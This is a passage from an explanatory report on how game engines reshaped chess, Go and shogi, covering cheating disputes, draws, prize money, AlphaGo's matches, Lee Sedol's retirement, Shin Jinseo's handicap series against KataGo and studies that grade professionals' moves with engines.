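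Niemann's admitted online cheating was better evidence than Carlsen's impressions because it raised the starting odds that he had cheated over the board. If one in 20 players with such a history cheated over the board, instead of one in 1,000, about 80 per cent of those scoring above 2.50 in the earlier example would be cheats. But cheating at home is far easier than cheating in a supervised hall, so online cheating may be weak evidence of cheating over the board. FIDE's investigation found no statistical evidence that Niemann had cheated over the board, so there was no suspicious score to combine with his history.

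In December 2023 FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. By then a judge had dismissed Niemann's $100 million lawsuit against Carlsen, Chess.com and others, and the parties had settled.

The rules in force in 2026 are meant to keep such disputes out of public view. Players can report suspicions privately to an arbiter or file a written complaint, which must remain confidential during the investigation. An accusation without reasonable grounds is an offence. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

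Kramnik tested those rules by publicly associating named players with cheating. In July 2026, FIDE's ethics commission decided that he had exposed them to "unjustified reputational and psychological harm". It did not rule on whether his statistical method worked, partly because he had not fully disclosed it. That makes false accusations harder to answer, because nobody else can work out how often the method flags honest players.

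### Openings, draws and Chess960

Engines also changed how players prepare. A grandmaster can check an opening at home with an engine, memorise the best replies, and play the first 20 or more moves from memory. Many players blame this preparation for draws, and the 2018 world championship match seemed to prove them right, as all 12 regular games were drawn.

The longer record of title matches does not show a steady rise:

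| Match | Draws | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| Karpov–Kasparov, 1984–85 | 40 of 48 | 83% |
| Kasparov–Kramnik, 2000 | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi, 2021 | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Nepomniachtchi–Ding, 2023 | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| Ding–Gukesh, 2024 | 9 of 14 | 64% |

These are selected matches between different pairs of players, so they cannot isolate the effect of engines. But Karpov and Kasparov drew most of their games when commercial chess computers were far weaker than either player, and recent champions have still lost games through their own mistakes.

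FIDE nevertheless discourages draws. In the 2026 match the players cannot agree to one before Black's 40th move. They also earn $200,000 for each win and split the rest of the fund equally, though the split makes this a weaker incentive than it appears. Except in a tie-break or a match with almost no draws, each player receives:

$1,250,000 + $100,000 × (wins − losses)

Two players who win one game each are therefore paid the same as if they had drawn both. The formula rewards a larger margin of victory, but gives players no financial reason to choose a risky game they are as likely to lose as to win.

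Faster games are another way to get decisive results, because players have less time to find the right defence. If the 2026 match is level after 14 games, the players move to tie-break games with 15 minutes each, then ten, then three, plus a few seconds per move. Faster chess is also becoming more common outside tie-breaks. FIDE's 2026 General Assembly approved a proposal on "Fast Standard" time limits, and the 2026 Esports World Cup includes chess.

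Chess960 tackles memorisation directly by randomising the starting position of the pieces behind the pawns. The bishops must stand on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then six squares for the queen, ten ways to place the knights, and only one arrangement of the king and rooks:

16 × 6 × 10 × 1 = 960

In Chess960, players usually learn the starting position shortly before the game, so they cannot prepare their opening moves in depth. Bobby Fischer introduced the format in 1996, a few months after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue, so people disliked memorised openings before engines became dominant. Chess960 does nothing to prevent cheating, because an engine can analyse any starting position. The Paris tournament that used scanners and signal detectors was a Chess960 event.

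### Audiences, prize money and livelihoods

Interest in chess grew enormously after engines overtook the best players, but mostly long afterwards.

| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | World championship prize fund | $3 million |
| March–August 2020 | Chess watched on the streaming site Twitch | 41.2 million hours |
| December 2022 | Registered Chess.com accounts | 100 million |
| 2024 | World championship prize fund | $2.5 million |
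| 2025 | Registered Chess.com accounts | 200 million |
| 2025 | Prize pool of the Paris Chess960 event | More than $680,000 |
| 2026 | World championship prize fund | $2.5 million |

The number of accounts overstates the number of active players, because some people have several and many stop playing. The timing makes engines an unlikely main cause of the boom, since a phone could beat grandmasters by 2009, more than a decade before the surge of 2020. Twitch viewing from March to August 2020 was four times that of the previous six months. Pandemic lockdowns and popular streamers taking up chess both coincided with that rise, so the figures cannot separate their effects. The Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* came out in October 2020, too late to explain the rise, though new registrations jumped again after its release.

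Engines probably helped keep the new audience. They give beginners an opponent at any level and show spectators who is winning. The 2026 title match broadcast includes a move predictor and estimates of each player's chances of winning, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). These features make elite chess easier to follow, but nobody has measured how many viewers they attract.

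A larger audience has not brought larger prizes in the title match. The 1990 fund of $3 million would be worth more than $7 million in today's money, nearly three times the 2026 fund. But the title match is only one event, and leading players now also earn money from sources such as online tournaments, sponsorship and streaming.

The grandmaster title carries no salary, and below the elite, people who make a living from chess usually combine work such as coaching, league games, writing and commentary. Engines have also created some work. The 2026 match pays €4,800 to its deputy chief arbiter, who also serves as fair-play officer. Success in streaming takes a different skill from winning games. Levy Rozman, one of the most popular chess broadcasters, has millions of YouTube subscribers but is an International Master, well below the world's best players.

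None of these figures shows whether an ordinary professional earns more than in 1997, or how many gave up.

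## How Go and shogi players reacted to defeat, and what became of their livelihoods

Go players had almost 19 years after Deep Blue's victory to prepare for a similar defeat, but few expected one soon. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A typical position offers far more legal moves than one in chess, and for years nobody knew how to make a program reliably judge who was ahead. In 2014 Crazy Stone, one of the best programs, still needed a head start of four stones to beat a Japanese professional.

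This handicap is a set of extra stones that the weaker side places on the board before the game begins. News reports of matches between people and machines often omit the handicap, though the score means little without it.

| Match | Human's handicap | Score (human–machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui–AlphaGo, October 2015 | None | 0–5 |
| Lee Sedol–AlphaGo, March 2016 | None | 1–4 |
| Ke Jie–AlphaGo, May 2017 | None | 0–3 |
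| Lee Sedol–HanDol, December 2019 | Two stones in games 1 and 3, none in game 2 | 1–2 |
| Shin Jinseo–KataGo, July 2026 | Two stones in every game | 2–1 |

### The AlphaGo match

Fan Hui was the European champion, but his professional rank was 2-dan on a scale that runs to 9-dan. "Before I played with AlphaGo, I thought I would win," he said in an interview that Scientific American carried in early 2016. Lee Sedol was a much stronger player. The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024) reports that he turned professional at 12 and reached 9-dan by 20. In the same article, the former professional Lee Hajin calls him an idol whom "everyone looked up to".

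Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. In a memoir, Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, a Korean player recalls that Go players were sure Lee would win and rated AlphaGo at about professional 5-dan. That was a fair estimate from the games against Fan, but AlphaGo had kept training in the five months since. The Korean public was confident too, although Byun (2017), in *Korean Conceptions of The Future*, suspects that some people only wanted to believe in human superiority.

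AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul, lost the fourth and won the fifth. The move that players remember best is move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Teachers had long advised against pressing down on a stone from that height, because it gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Commentators at first wondered whether the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in 10,000.

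Fan, who was watching, said that move 37 was not a human move and then called it beautiful. Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until that move convinced him it was creative. When a computer surprised Kasparov with a move in 1997, he suspected that a grandmaster was secretly helping it. The Go players were more willing to credit the machine, perhaps because DeepMind had already published its method and because Fan, a fellow professional, was advising the company.

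Lee's defeat still hurt. After losing the third game, he apologised for disappointing people and said that Lee Sedol had lost, not humanity. He won the fourth game after wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's at move 78, when the program evaluated the position incorrectly. In 2019 he played down that victory, describing AlphaGo's incorrect response to the move as a bug.

### Ke Jie's preparation and defeat

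In March 2016 Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, said that AlphaGo could not beat him. Around the new year, a few months before the two met in Wuzhen in May 2017, AlphaGo played fast online games under the name Master and won all 60 that counted, including some against Ke. He wrote afterwards that no human had come near the truth of Go.

Ke then used one of AlphaGo's favourite openings against it, according to *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (Sun, 2017). The opening was an early invasion of the corner at the point three lines from each edge, which few professionals played at the time. In its account of the match, Google's *アルファ碁、次の一手*, DeepMind cites the opening as evidence that AlphaGo was more a source of inspiration for players than a rival. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Ke did choose the opening for the most important match of his career.

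Ke Jie lost the first game to AlphaGo by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and then lost the other two. The first game was less close than the score suggests, because AlphaGo played to maximize its chance of winning, not the size of its lead, and would give up points for safety when it was ahead. Ke said that AlphaGo had seemed quite human a year earlier but had become like a god of Go. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition. Ke kept playing and soon won more than 20 games in a row against human opponents.

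### Lee Sedol's retirement and his later accounts

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Yonhap's headline, as listed in the writer Gwern's *‘AlphaGo’ directory*, attributed his retirement to his being "unable to win over AI Go players". AI may not have been his only reason. He had been in dispute with the Korean professionals' association over membership fees since 2016, and he was past the age at which most Go champions peak.

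That December he played his farewell series against HanDol, a Korean program. The Korea Times (2021) reports that he won the first game with a two-stone handicap, though he had expected to lose even that one, then lost the second without a handicap and lost the last.

In August 2026 Lee gave a fuller explanation in a newspaper interview, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* ("I too am someone who lost a job to AI"; Yeon, 2026). He had wanted to advance the technique of Go, show other players the way and inspire them. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he could no longer do that, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. He also said he had learned Go as an art, which should have no correct answer, but players now study with the answer sheet in front of them.

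In 2019, then, Lee emphasised that he could never again be the best, which in Petriglieri's terms is mainly a loss of value. In 2026 he emphasised that he could no longer lead, which is mainly a loss of meaning. He had already made the complaint about art, however. On Margins, a Korean reading site, the description of a 2025 book quotes Lee as saying he retired because the art he had learned had collapsed. He may have had all these reasons in 2019 and stressed different ones to different interviewers, or his understanding of the decision may have changed over time.

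Lee Se-dol clearly left Go because the work had lost its meaning, so he is a poor example of a machine replacing paid labour. He told Yeon, with a laugh, that he was "in a way" the first person to lose a job in the AI era. But nobody dismissed him or barred him from tournaments, and he stopped playing more than three years after the AlphaGo match. By 2026 he was a professor at a science and technology university and had written books and designed board games. That October the broadcaster KBS presented *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, a five-part series in which he tries jobs such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) calls him "officially unemployed" but also lists his university lectures and television work.

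Lee was more positive about AI in 2026 than his retirement might suggest. He told Yeon that he would certainly play AlphaGo again, that it was an honour to have been first, and that better preparation might have changed a great deal. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (Jang, 2026) reports that in September he said he and Shin Jinseo, the current world number one, were as far apart as heaven and earth, and that Go had shown how quickly people improve by learning from AI. He can believe that AI made players stronger and also that it spoiled what he valued in the game, without contradicting himself.

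### Authority and teaching after AlphaGo

Lee is one very famous player. The broadest set of interviews is in a book by the Korean novelist and former journalist Chang Kang-myoung, which Librairie Coréenne lists in English as *The future came first*. Chang spoke to 30 current and former professionals and six other Go experts. Because he included people who had left the profession, his interviews have less survivorship bias than most such work. But Chang chose whom to interview, and he was looking for lessons about what AI would do to other fields, including his own, literature.

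According to Margins, Chang argues that AI can destroy experts' authority and pride even if it leaves their jobs alone. Professionals had considered themselves the highest authorities on Go, but after AlphaGo they had to discard theories they had known all their lives and relearn the game from a machine. Chang also found changes in how people watch Go. Baduk TV, Korea's Go channel, now displays win probabilities from the free program KataGo, so viewers who know only the rules can immediately see when a champion has blundered or a professional commentator has misjudged the position.

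Even the best players can't always explain what the machine is doing. Kim, a leading professional, told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension" (quoted in a computer-chess forum post; towforce, 2026, *Article*). This is a practical problem for teachers, who used to be able to give the reason for a move they recommended. Now they may know only that KataGo recommends it, which a student with a laptop can find out alone.

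Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now practise with programs like KataGo every day and reproduce their moves instead of developing a personal style. Some critics regard this as the end of creativity in Go, a claim that depends partly on how varied the moves have become. The abstract for a Santa Fe Institute talk, *AI*, raises the question of what mission masters have if AI can supply the strategy, after they spent 500 years building on their predecessors' knowledge of it.

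Other players welcomed the change. Fan became an adviser to DeepMind and said that playing AlphaGo had improved his Go, though his tie to the company makes him a less independent witness. Cheap programs also gave strong practice to people who lived far from a good academy or were outside the leading study groups. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament (Griffin, 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*). Wider access to training may have helped her, but women had beaten the best men before. Rui Naiwei won the Guksu, one of Korea's oldest titles, in 2000 by defeating two of the strongest players in the world.

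### Prize money and sponsorship

Top Go players still earn well, at least in Korea and China. In June 2026 Wang Xinghao, the Chinese number four, received 300 million won (about 200,000 dollars) for winning the LG Cup in Korea, and the runner-up received 100 million, according to Star News Korea (2026). Shin Jin-seo won more than 1 billion won in prize money every year from 2020 to 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*. The winner of a Korean tournament open only to 9-dan players earned 50 million won in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo 9-dan Wins Dongseo Food's '25th Maxim Coffee Cup Ibsinchoegang Tournament'*. Shin's prize money in each of those four years was at least 20 times that amount.

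These figures don't show steady growth. The LG Cup also paid its winner 300 million won in February 2016, a month before the AlphaGo match, and inflation has since reduced the value of that sum by about a fifth. But sponsors have created new events. China held the first Beihai Xinye World Go Open in 2025, which Wang also won. In Japan, the company Teikei began sponsoring three tournaments in 2021, and CWI's *Teikei Cups* lists a 2026 winner for one of them, the Shunei Cup.

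Japan also had the most striking cut in prize money, at the Honinbo, the country's oldest Go title. The newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* has long sponsored it. For 2024 the first prize fell from 28 million yen to 8.5 million, a drop of 70 per cent, and the final went from best of seven games to best of five. The cut came eight years after AlphaGo, but a newspaper that was losing readers would have had reason to save money even if no computer could play Go. Daily newspaper circulation in Japan fell by some 10 million copies between 2000 and 2016, to about 43 million, and then to 29 million in 2023.

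Prizes are also a poor measure of how ordinary professionals are doing, since many of them earn much of their income from lessons. Their livelihoods depend more on how many people want to learn the game than on the size of the LG Cup prize.

### Did AI drive people away from Go?

The number of new professionals is a poor measure of interest in the career because Go associations decide how many to admit each year. Intake can stay constant even when far fewer children hope to turn professional. The number of amateurs is a better guide to demand for lessons, and an annual leisure survey in Japan has estimated it for many years.

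| Year | People in Japan who played Go |
|---|---|
| 2009 | About 6.4 million |
| 2015 | About 2.5 million |
| 2022 | About 1.3 million |

The number of players fell by 61 per cent in the six years before the AlphaGo match (about 15 per cent a year) and by 48 per cent over the next seven years (about 9 per cent a year). Estimates for a minority hobby are noisy, and the pandemic affected the later period. But the decline was well under way by 2015, so AI cannot have started it, and it did not speed up afterwards.

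Falling births make it harder to isolate AlphaGo's effect on Korean Go academies. About 445,000 children were born in Korea in 2009 and 303,000 in 2019, so the country had roughly a third fewer seven-year-olds in 2026 than in 2016. An academy that kept attracting the same share of local children would have lost about a third of its beginners for that reason alone. Computer games and other after-school lessons had also been competing with Go long before AlphaGo.

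Korean universities have the same shortage of young people. Myongji University opened a department of Go studies in 1997 and decided to stop admitting students from 2025, citing falling interest in the game among other reasons. AI may have contributed by making a career in Go less attractive, but the university was also merging with another college and had fewer applicants to compete for, so it might have closed a small department anyway.

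In *8 years later*, written for Google's website, Lee (2024) recalled that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match. He was unlikely to criticize AlphaGo in an anniversary piece for Google, but a rise in interest after such a widely watched event is believable, though it could have been brief. To separate AI's effect from the older decline, researchers would need yearly counts of academy pupils from well before 2016, adjusted for the number of children, and a comparison with a similar activity in which AI played no part.

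### Shogi's public matches against computers

Shogi, or Japanese chess, offers a partial comparison because its professionals lost to machines at about the same time and in the same country. Shogi is harder for computers than chess because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The professionals' defeats came gradually and in public, mostly in Denosen, a series run by Dwango, the company behind the video site Niconico.

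| Year | Human side | Result for the humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yonenaga Kunio, a retired champion | Lost the only game |
| 2013 | Five professionals | 1 win, 3 losses, 1 draw |
| 2014 | Five professionals | 1 win, 4 losses |
| 2015 | Five professionals | 3 wins, 2 losses |
| 2016 | Yamasaki Takayuki | Lost both games |
| 2017 | Sato Amahiko, holder of the Meijin title | Lost both games |

The human victory in 2015 was less impressive than the score suggests, because the professionals could practise against the programs beforehand and two of them exploited faults they had found. Nagase Takuya declined to promote his bishop, which is legal but almost never sensible. The opposing program did not recognise the resulting check and forfeited the game by failing to respond to it. Akutsu Chikara lured another program into a known blunder, and its developer resigned after 21 moves.

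The organisers ended the series after Sato lost the 2017 match. The professional Kimura Kazuki discussed the defeat the following year in a university lecture, *人工知能について思うこと*. He said the organisers had chosen a limit of five hours per player to suit the human, since three was too short and six too tiring, and he accepted that people could play at full strength under those conditions. He also explained that professionals both play in tournaments and teach amateurs. Sato's loss concerned only the tournament play. Reaching professional level takes about ten years, and took Kimura twelve, so any effect on recruitment would have taken years to show.

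### The accusation against Miura Hiroyuki

In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Miura Hiroyuki, a leading player who had lost to a computer in the 2013 match, until the end of the year. Other players suspected him of consulting a program on his phone during games. They pointed to his absences from the board and to how often his moves matched a program's. The suspension kept him out of the final of the Ryuo, one of shogi's richest titles, which was due to begin within days.

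An independent committee reported in December that it had found no evidence of cheating. Video did not support a claim that the suspended player had left one game for about half an hour, and other professionals' moves matched the program's about as often as his did. The committee still considered the suspension understandable because the association had so little time before the title match.

The association's president, Tanigawa Koji, resigned in January 2017, and its members voted to dismiss three directors the next month. In May the association settled with Miura. He returned to competition but never got back his place in that final. By then the association had also banned phones during games. An earlier ban would have protected Miura as well as his opponents, because players would have had much less reason to suspect him.

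### Shogi's popularity under Fujii Sota

Fujii Sota turned professional at 14, in the month of Miura's suspension. He won his first 29 official games, a run that ended in July 2017, weeks after Sato's second loss to a computer. The streak made him a national celebrity. In October 2023 he became the first player to hold all eight major titles at once, and that year he earned about 186 million yen in prizes and fees, breaking Habu Yoshiharu's 1995 record.

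In the same leisure survey, the number of people playing shogi rose from about 5.3 million in 2016 to 7 million in 2017, so the game had its best year in some time in the same year as the machines' final victory. By 2022 the number had fallen to about 4.6 million, though Fujii was still winning titles. His success clearly kept the public and sponsors interested in professional shogi, and several titles gained corporate sponsors alongside the newspapers, but it did not permanently increase the number of people who play.

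Fujii trains with programs, so AI may have contributed to his success, but his rivals use them too. The comparison with Go suggests that a community's fortunes after machines overtake it depend heavily on whether it happens to produce a star, but one star and two games are too few to establish the size of the effect.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul, taking a two-stone handicap in each, and won the series 2–1. According to Lee Ha-young's preview, *2점 깔고 도전합니다* (2026), Shin would have five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo would have to make each move within 20 seconds. He told the Korean Go association that beating AI without a handicap was impossible. He thought he would be the favourite with three stones and chose two because it seemed worth a try.

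Lantz, in *go lives*, describes a two-stone handicap as roughly equivalent to one extra move at the start, which is worth a lot between strong players. At the start of the second and third games, KataGo estimated that Shin was 18½ points ahead and had a 99 per cent chance of winning. That percentage is not a realistic forecast for a human, because it is calculated as if both sides will play about as well as KataGo.

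Shin's estimated 99 per cent chance of winning the first game began to slip after move 70, and he was behind by move 102, according to ITHome's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo* (2026). He resigned after 245 moves. In the second game, he steered play into a long standard sequence that filled almost a quarter of the board by move 53 and left KataGo less room for complications. He had spent over a month preparing his strategy, according to Jeong's *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026), a column full of praise for the match's sponsor. At move 160 he cut off some of KataGo's stones, which gained territory but complicated the game, and his estimated chances fell as low as 89 per cent before he recovered. He won by 4½ points after 290 moves.

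The third game was calmer, and he won it by 11½ points, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo* (2026). His fees and bonuses totaled 250 million won (about 170,000 dollars), and he also won a car.

The margins make it possible to estimate how much ground he lost in the games he won:

points lost = estimated lead at the start − winning margin

This means Shin lost 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third, or roughly a tenth of a point or less per move. He may have given up some of those points deliberately, since a player who is ahead can sensibly trade points for safety. But KataGo gained on him in all three games, and he would probably have lost each of them without the handicap.

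Some coverage claimed much more. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline and calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. But in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games with no handicap. He slowly encircled a group of KataGo's stones, and the program failed to detect the danger. Researchers had found this trick by training another program to attack KataGo. Lee Sedol had also won a two-stone game against the program HanDol in 2019. ITHome makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo with two stones in an official game.

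Shin described his result more modestly than the headlines did, saying that he had not beaten AI but was convinced he had narrowed the gap (Kim Eun-young, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*). He may have narrowed it, but three games can't confirm this because no leading professional had previously played an official series against KataGo on the same terms.

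## How AI changed the quality and variety of Go players' moves

Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo tested one player over three games, but researchers can now use engines to grade the millions of moves in databases of professional Go. The grades show that professionals play the opening much better than they did before AlphaGo. It is less clear whether they also judge unfamiliar positions better, or whether AI has helped the best players more than the rest.

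### How an engine grades a move

A modern Go engine uses a neural network to estimate each side's chance of winning and refines those estimates by searching through promising moves. To measure the quality of a player's move, researchers compare the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the engine chooses in the same position.

Three papers use this comparison in slightly different forms. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, called the difference the human–AI gap and measured it with Leela Zero, a free program built on DeepMind's published methods:

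gap = V(after engine's move) − V(after player's move)

Here V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning, as a percentage. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also used Leela Zero, but they reversed the sign and averaged over a player's first 15 moves in a game:

move quality = (1/15) × Σ [V(after player's move) − V(after engine's move)]

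Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo and put the result on a scale where 100 means that the player lost nothing:

decision quality index = 100 − [V(after engine's move) − V(after player's move)]

In a hypothetical example, a player's winning chance would be 54 per cent after the engine's move but is 51 per cent after the player's own move. The 3-point gap gives a move quality of −3 for that move and a decision quality index of 97.

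Very different games can have the same average loss per move. Suppose that in 15 opening moves a player matches the engine nine times, loses 2 percentage points of winning chance on each of four moves, and loses 4 and 18 points on the other two. The total loss is 30 points, or 2 per move. A player who lost exactly 2 points on every move would have the same average without making a serious mistake. Choi and colleagues therefore also counted errors, meaning moves after which the player's winning chance was at least 10 points lower than after their previous move, and recorded each player's largest drop.

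### The size of the improvement

The longest record comes from Shin and colleagues (2023), who graded 5.86 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. In a model that controls for the player and the move number, an ordinary move was 0.60 percentage points better after superhuman programs arrived than before.

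That model compares players with their own earlier records, so the retirement of weak players cannot explain the rise. It does not adjust for age, and players are usually better at 22 than they were at 17. But young professionals also improved with age during the previous six decades, when average quality barely changed.

Choi and colleagues (2023) graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. Before February 2017, when the first public program stronger than any human appeared, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less, or roughly 30 per cent. Errors fell by 34 per cent and the size of the largest drop by 22 per cent. The average player made only 0.13 errors per game, which suggests that these two measures also cover only the opening.

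The gain built up gradually. Choi and colleagues fitted a second model that allows for the slow improvement already under way before 2017. From its coefficients, the gain over that earlier trend was:

gain in quarter t = −1.007 + 0.116 × t

The gain was 0.15 points in the second quarter of 2017 (t = 10) and 1.31 points in the last quarter of 2019 (t = 20). This rise is what one would expect if professionals were studying with the programs and getting better at it. At the pre-2017 rate of 0.007 points a quarter, the same progress would have taken decades.

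### Watching AlphaGo and studying with a program

Professionals could watch AlphaGo play from March 2016, but they could not use it themselves. DeepMind published AlphaGo's games, including 50 against itself, and players argued about the reasons for its moves. Players could run Leela Zero, released in October 2017, on their own computers. With a free viewer, they could load their own games, see several candidate moves with a winning chance for each, try an alternative and see the program's reply.

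Shin and colleagues (2020) studied what 357 Korean professionals learned from AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and from the later release of Leela Zero, using matches from January 2014 to March 2020. They had the results of 30,995 matches, but their 1.36 million recorded moves, at an average of 216 per game, cover only about 6,300 games. The gap between the players' moves and the AI's hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's win, then clearly narrowed once Leela Zero was available.

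This fits the timing in Choi and colleagues' model, although they count from eight months earlier, when an older program called Leela received an update in February 2017. Their formula gives a gain of only 0.39 points by the end of 2017, less than a third of the gain two years later.

South Korea's compulsory military service offers a better test than a before–after comparison because it delayed some players' access to Go programs. Conscripts serve for 18 to 24 months. During that time, players could play at most about one tournament game a month and lacked the time and the powerful computer needed to study with a program. Shin and colleagues compared players who spent at least six months in the army after the programs appeared with players who did not.

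| Period | Extra change in the gap for players with access (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | −0.08 | −0.34 to 0.18 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | −0.28 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

A negative number means that players with access improved more. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. The second row is good evidence that access to the programs helped. But the first row's interval includes an effect as large as the second row's, so watching AlphaGo may have taught players something that the data are too sparse to detect.

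Leela Zero showed players its reasoning, though never in words, and they could also use it every day to evaluate any position. Players who improved with it may have benefited from the amount of practice, the feedback on their own mistakes, or seeing the program's plans, and the study cannot separate these effects.

Conscripts missed both the software and conversations with colleagues who were using it. Shin and colleagues found no clear effect of service on play before AlphaGo, but being out of touch for a year and a half does less harm when openings change slowly. Some of the benefit of access may therefore have come from other people.

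Weaker programs seem to have helped professionals less. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far below professional level, but their data begin in 2015 and so include very little play from before the release. In chess, by contrast, early computers did help players, but mainly those the computers could already beat.

### Which moves improved, and whose

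In the Korean games, the average loss per move is small at the start, grows as the two sides' stones come into conflict, and shrinks again near the end, when few sensible moves remain. After Leela Zero's release, the average loss fell only for moves 1 to 50. Shin and colleagues (2020) saw no change between moves 51 and 140, where the loss is largest.

Choi and colleagues (2023) split the players at the median age, about 27, and found that the younger half improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than the older half. The two groups' move quality had followed parallel trends before 2017, which makes it less likely that the younger players would have improved faster without the programs. Because many older players also used the programs, the difference understates how much the programs helped younger players. Players from China and South Korea also improved more than players from Japan,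 where public interest in AlphaGo had been much lower.

The younger players' extra gain was concentrated in the opening as well. It averaged 0.203 points over moves 1 to 30 but only 0.050 over moves 1 to 180. The difference between those averages gives an estimate for the later moves:

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02 points per move

Young players gained about ten times as much per move in the first 30 moves as in the next 150. This ratio is approximate because some games end before move 180.

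### Memorised openings or better judgement

Memorisation could explain why the gains are concentrated in the opening. A professional can study the program's recommended sequences at home and replay them, much as chess grandmasters do, without understanding why they work. Shin and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in several ways.

First, the researchers removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves also improved after 2016, which rules out the simplest version of the memorisation account, in which players gain only by copying the best move. Players may still have copied some of the remaining moves, because they trained with other programs and earlier versions. A move that someone learned from Leela Zero in 2018 could be KataGo's second choice and would then count as the player's own.

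Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99 per cent of games differ from every earlier game in the database by move 21, so nobody could have memorised the right answer for the whole board. In another test, players' replies just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations had also got better.

These are better tests, but memorised corner sequences weaken them. Much of the opening takes place in the four corners, and players learn standard sequences for a single corner, so a board can be new as a whole while each of its corners is familiar. A player at move 30 may be starting a corner sequence they have already practised with a program, and they may also have studied how to punish the usual mistakes in it. Deciding which sequence suits the rest of the board still takes judgement, so the improvement in moves 21 to 50 probably comes from both memorisation and judgement.

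Exact matches with the engine suggest that players learned specific moves. Younger players' rate of choosing Leela Zero's top-ranked move rose 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, but their rate of choosing any of its top five moves rose only 1.8 points more (Choi and colleagues, 2023). Part of the younger players' extra gain therefore came from replacing a good move with the top-ranked one.

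Fewer losses in the middle of the game, where positions are too varied to prepare, would be the best evidence of improved judgement. The Korean data show no such reduction, but measuring losses in winning percentages could hide an improvement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mistake losing one point of territory lowers a player's winning chance from 50 to 42 per cent in an even game, but only from 95 to 94 per cent when the player is far ahead. If better openings keep games even for longer, the same middle-game mistakes will lower winning chances by more than they used to. Players could then make smaller mistakes and still lose as many percentage points. Measuring losses in territory, which KataGo can estimate, would remove much of this problem.

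The data indicate that professionals now know better openings and play the next 30 or so moves better than they used to. Nobody has yet shown that AI improved their judgement in the complicated fighting after that.

### The problem of grading people by an engine's preferences

All these scores measure how closely a person's play agrees with an engine's evaluations. Professionals have spent years studying with similar engines, so their agreement was almost certain to rise. If an engine rates one of two equally good moves higher, a player who learns to choose that move will appear to improve.

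One attempt to validate the human–AI gap examined an online tournament game from September 2020 in which a 13-year-old professional had used a program to cheat, as she later confessed. Shin and colleagues (2020) found that her average loss in that game's opening was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. This confirms that the measure can detect an engine's moves, but it doesn't help determine whether an honest player has learned to understand Go or only to imitate a program.

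The engines are also sometimes wrong. KataGo's grades would have been useless in the encirclements that Kellin Pelrine used to beat it. But such positions are rare in professional games, and no human can beat these programs without a handicap or a trick like Pelrine's. Their grades are therefore much better evidence of a move's quality than another professional's opinion.

The results of games between people provide a check that does not depend on an engine. In the Korean games, over roughly the first 150 moves, winners' moves lost an average of 3.43 points each and losers' moves lost 3.88. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the variation between moves.

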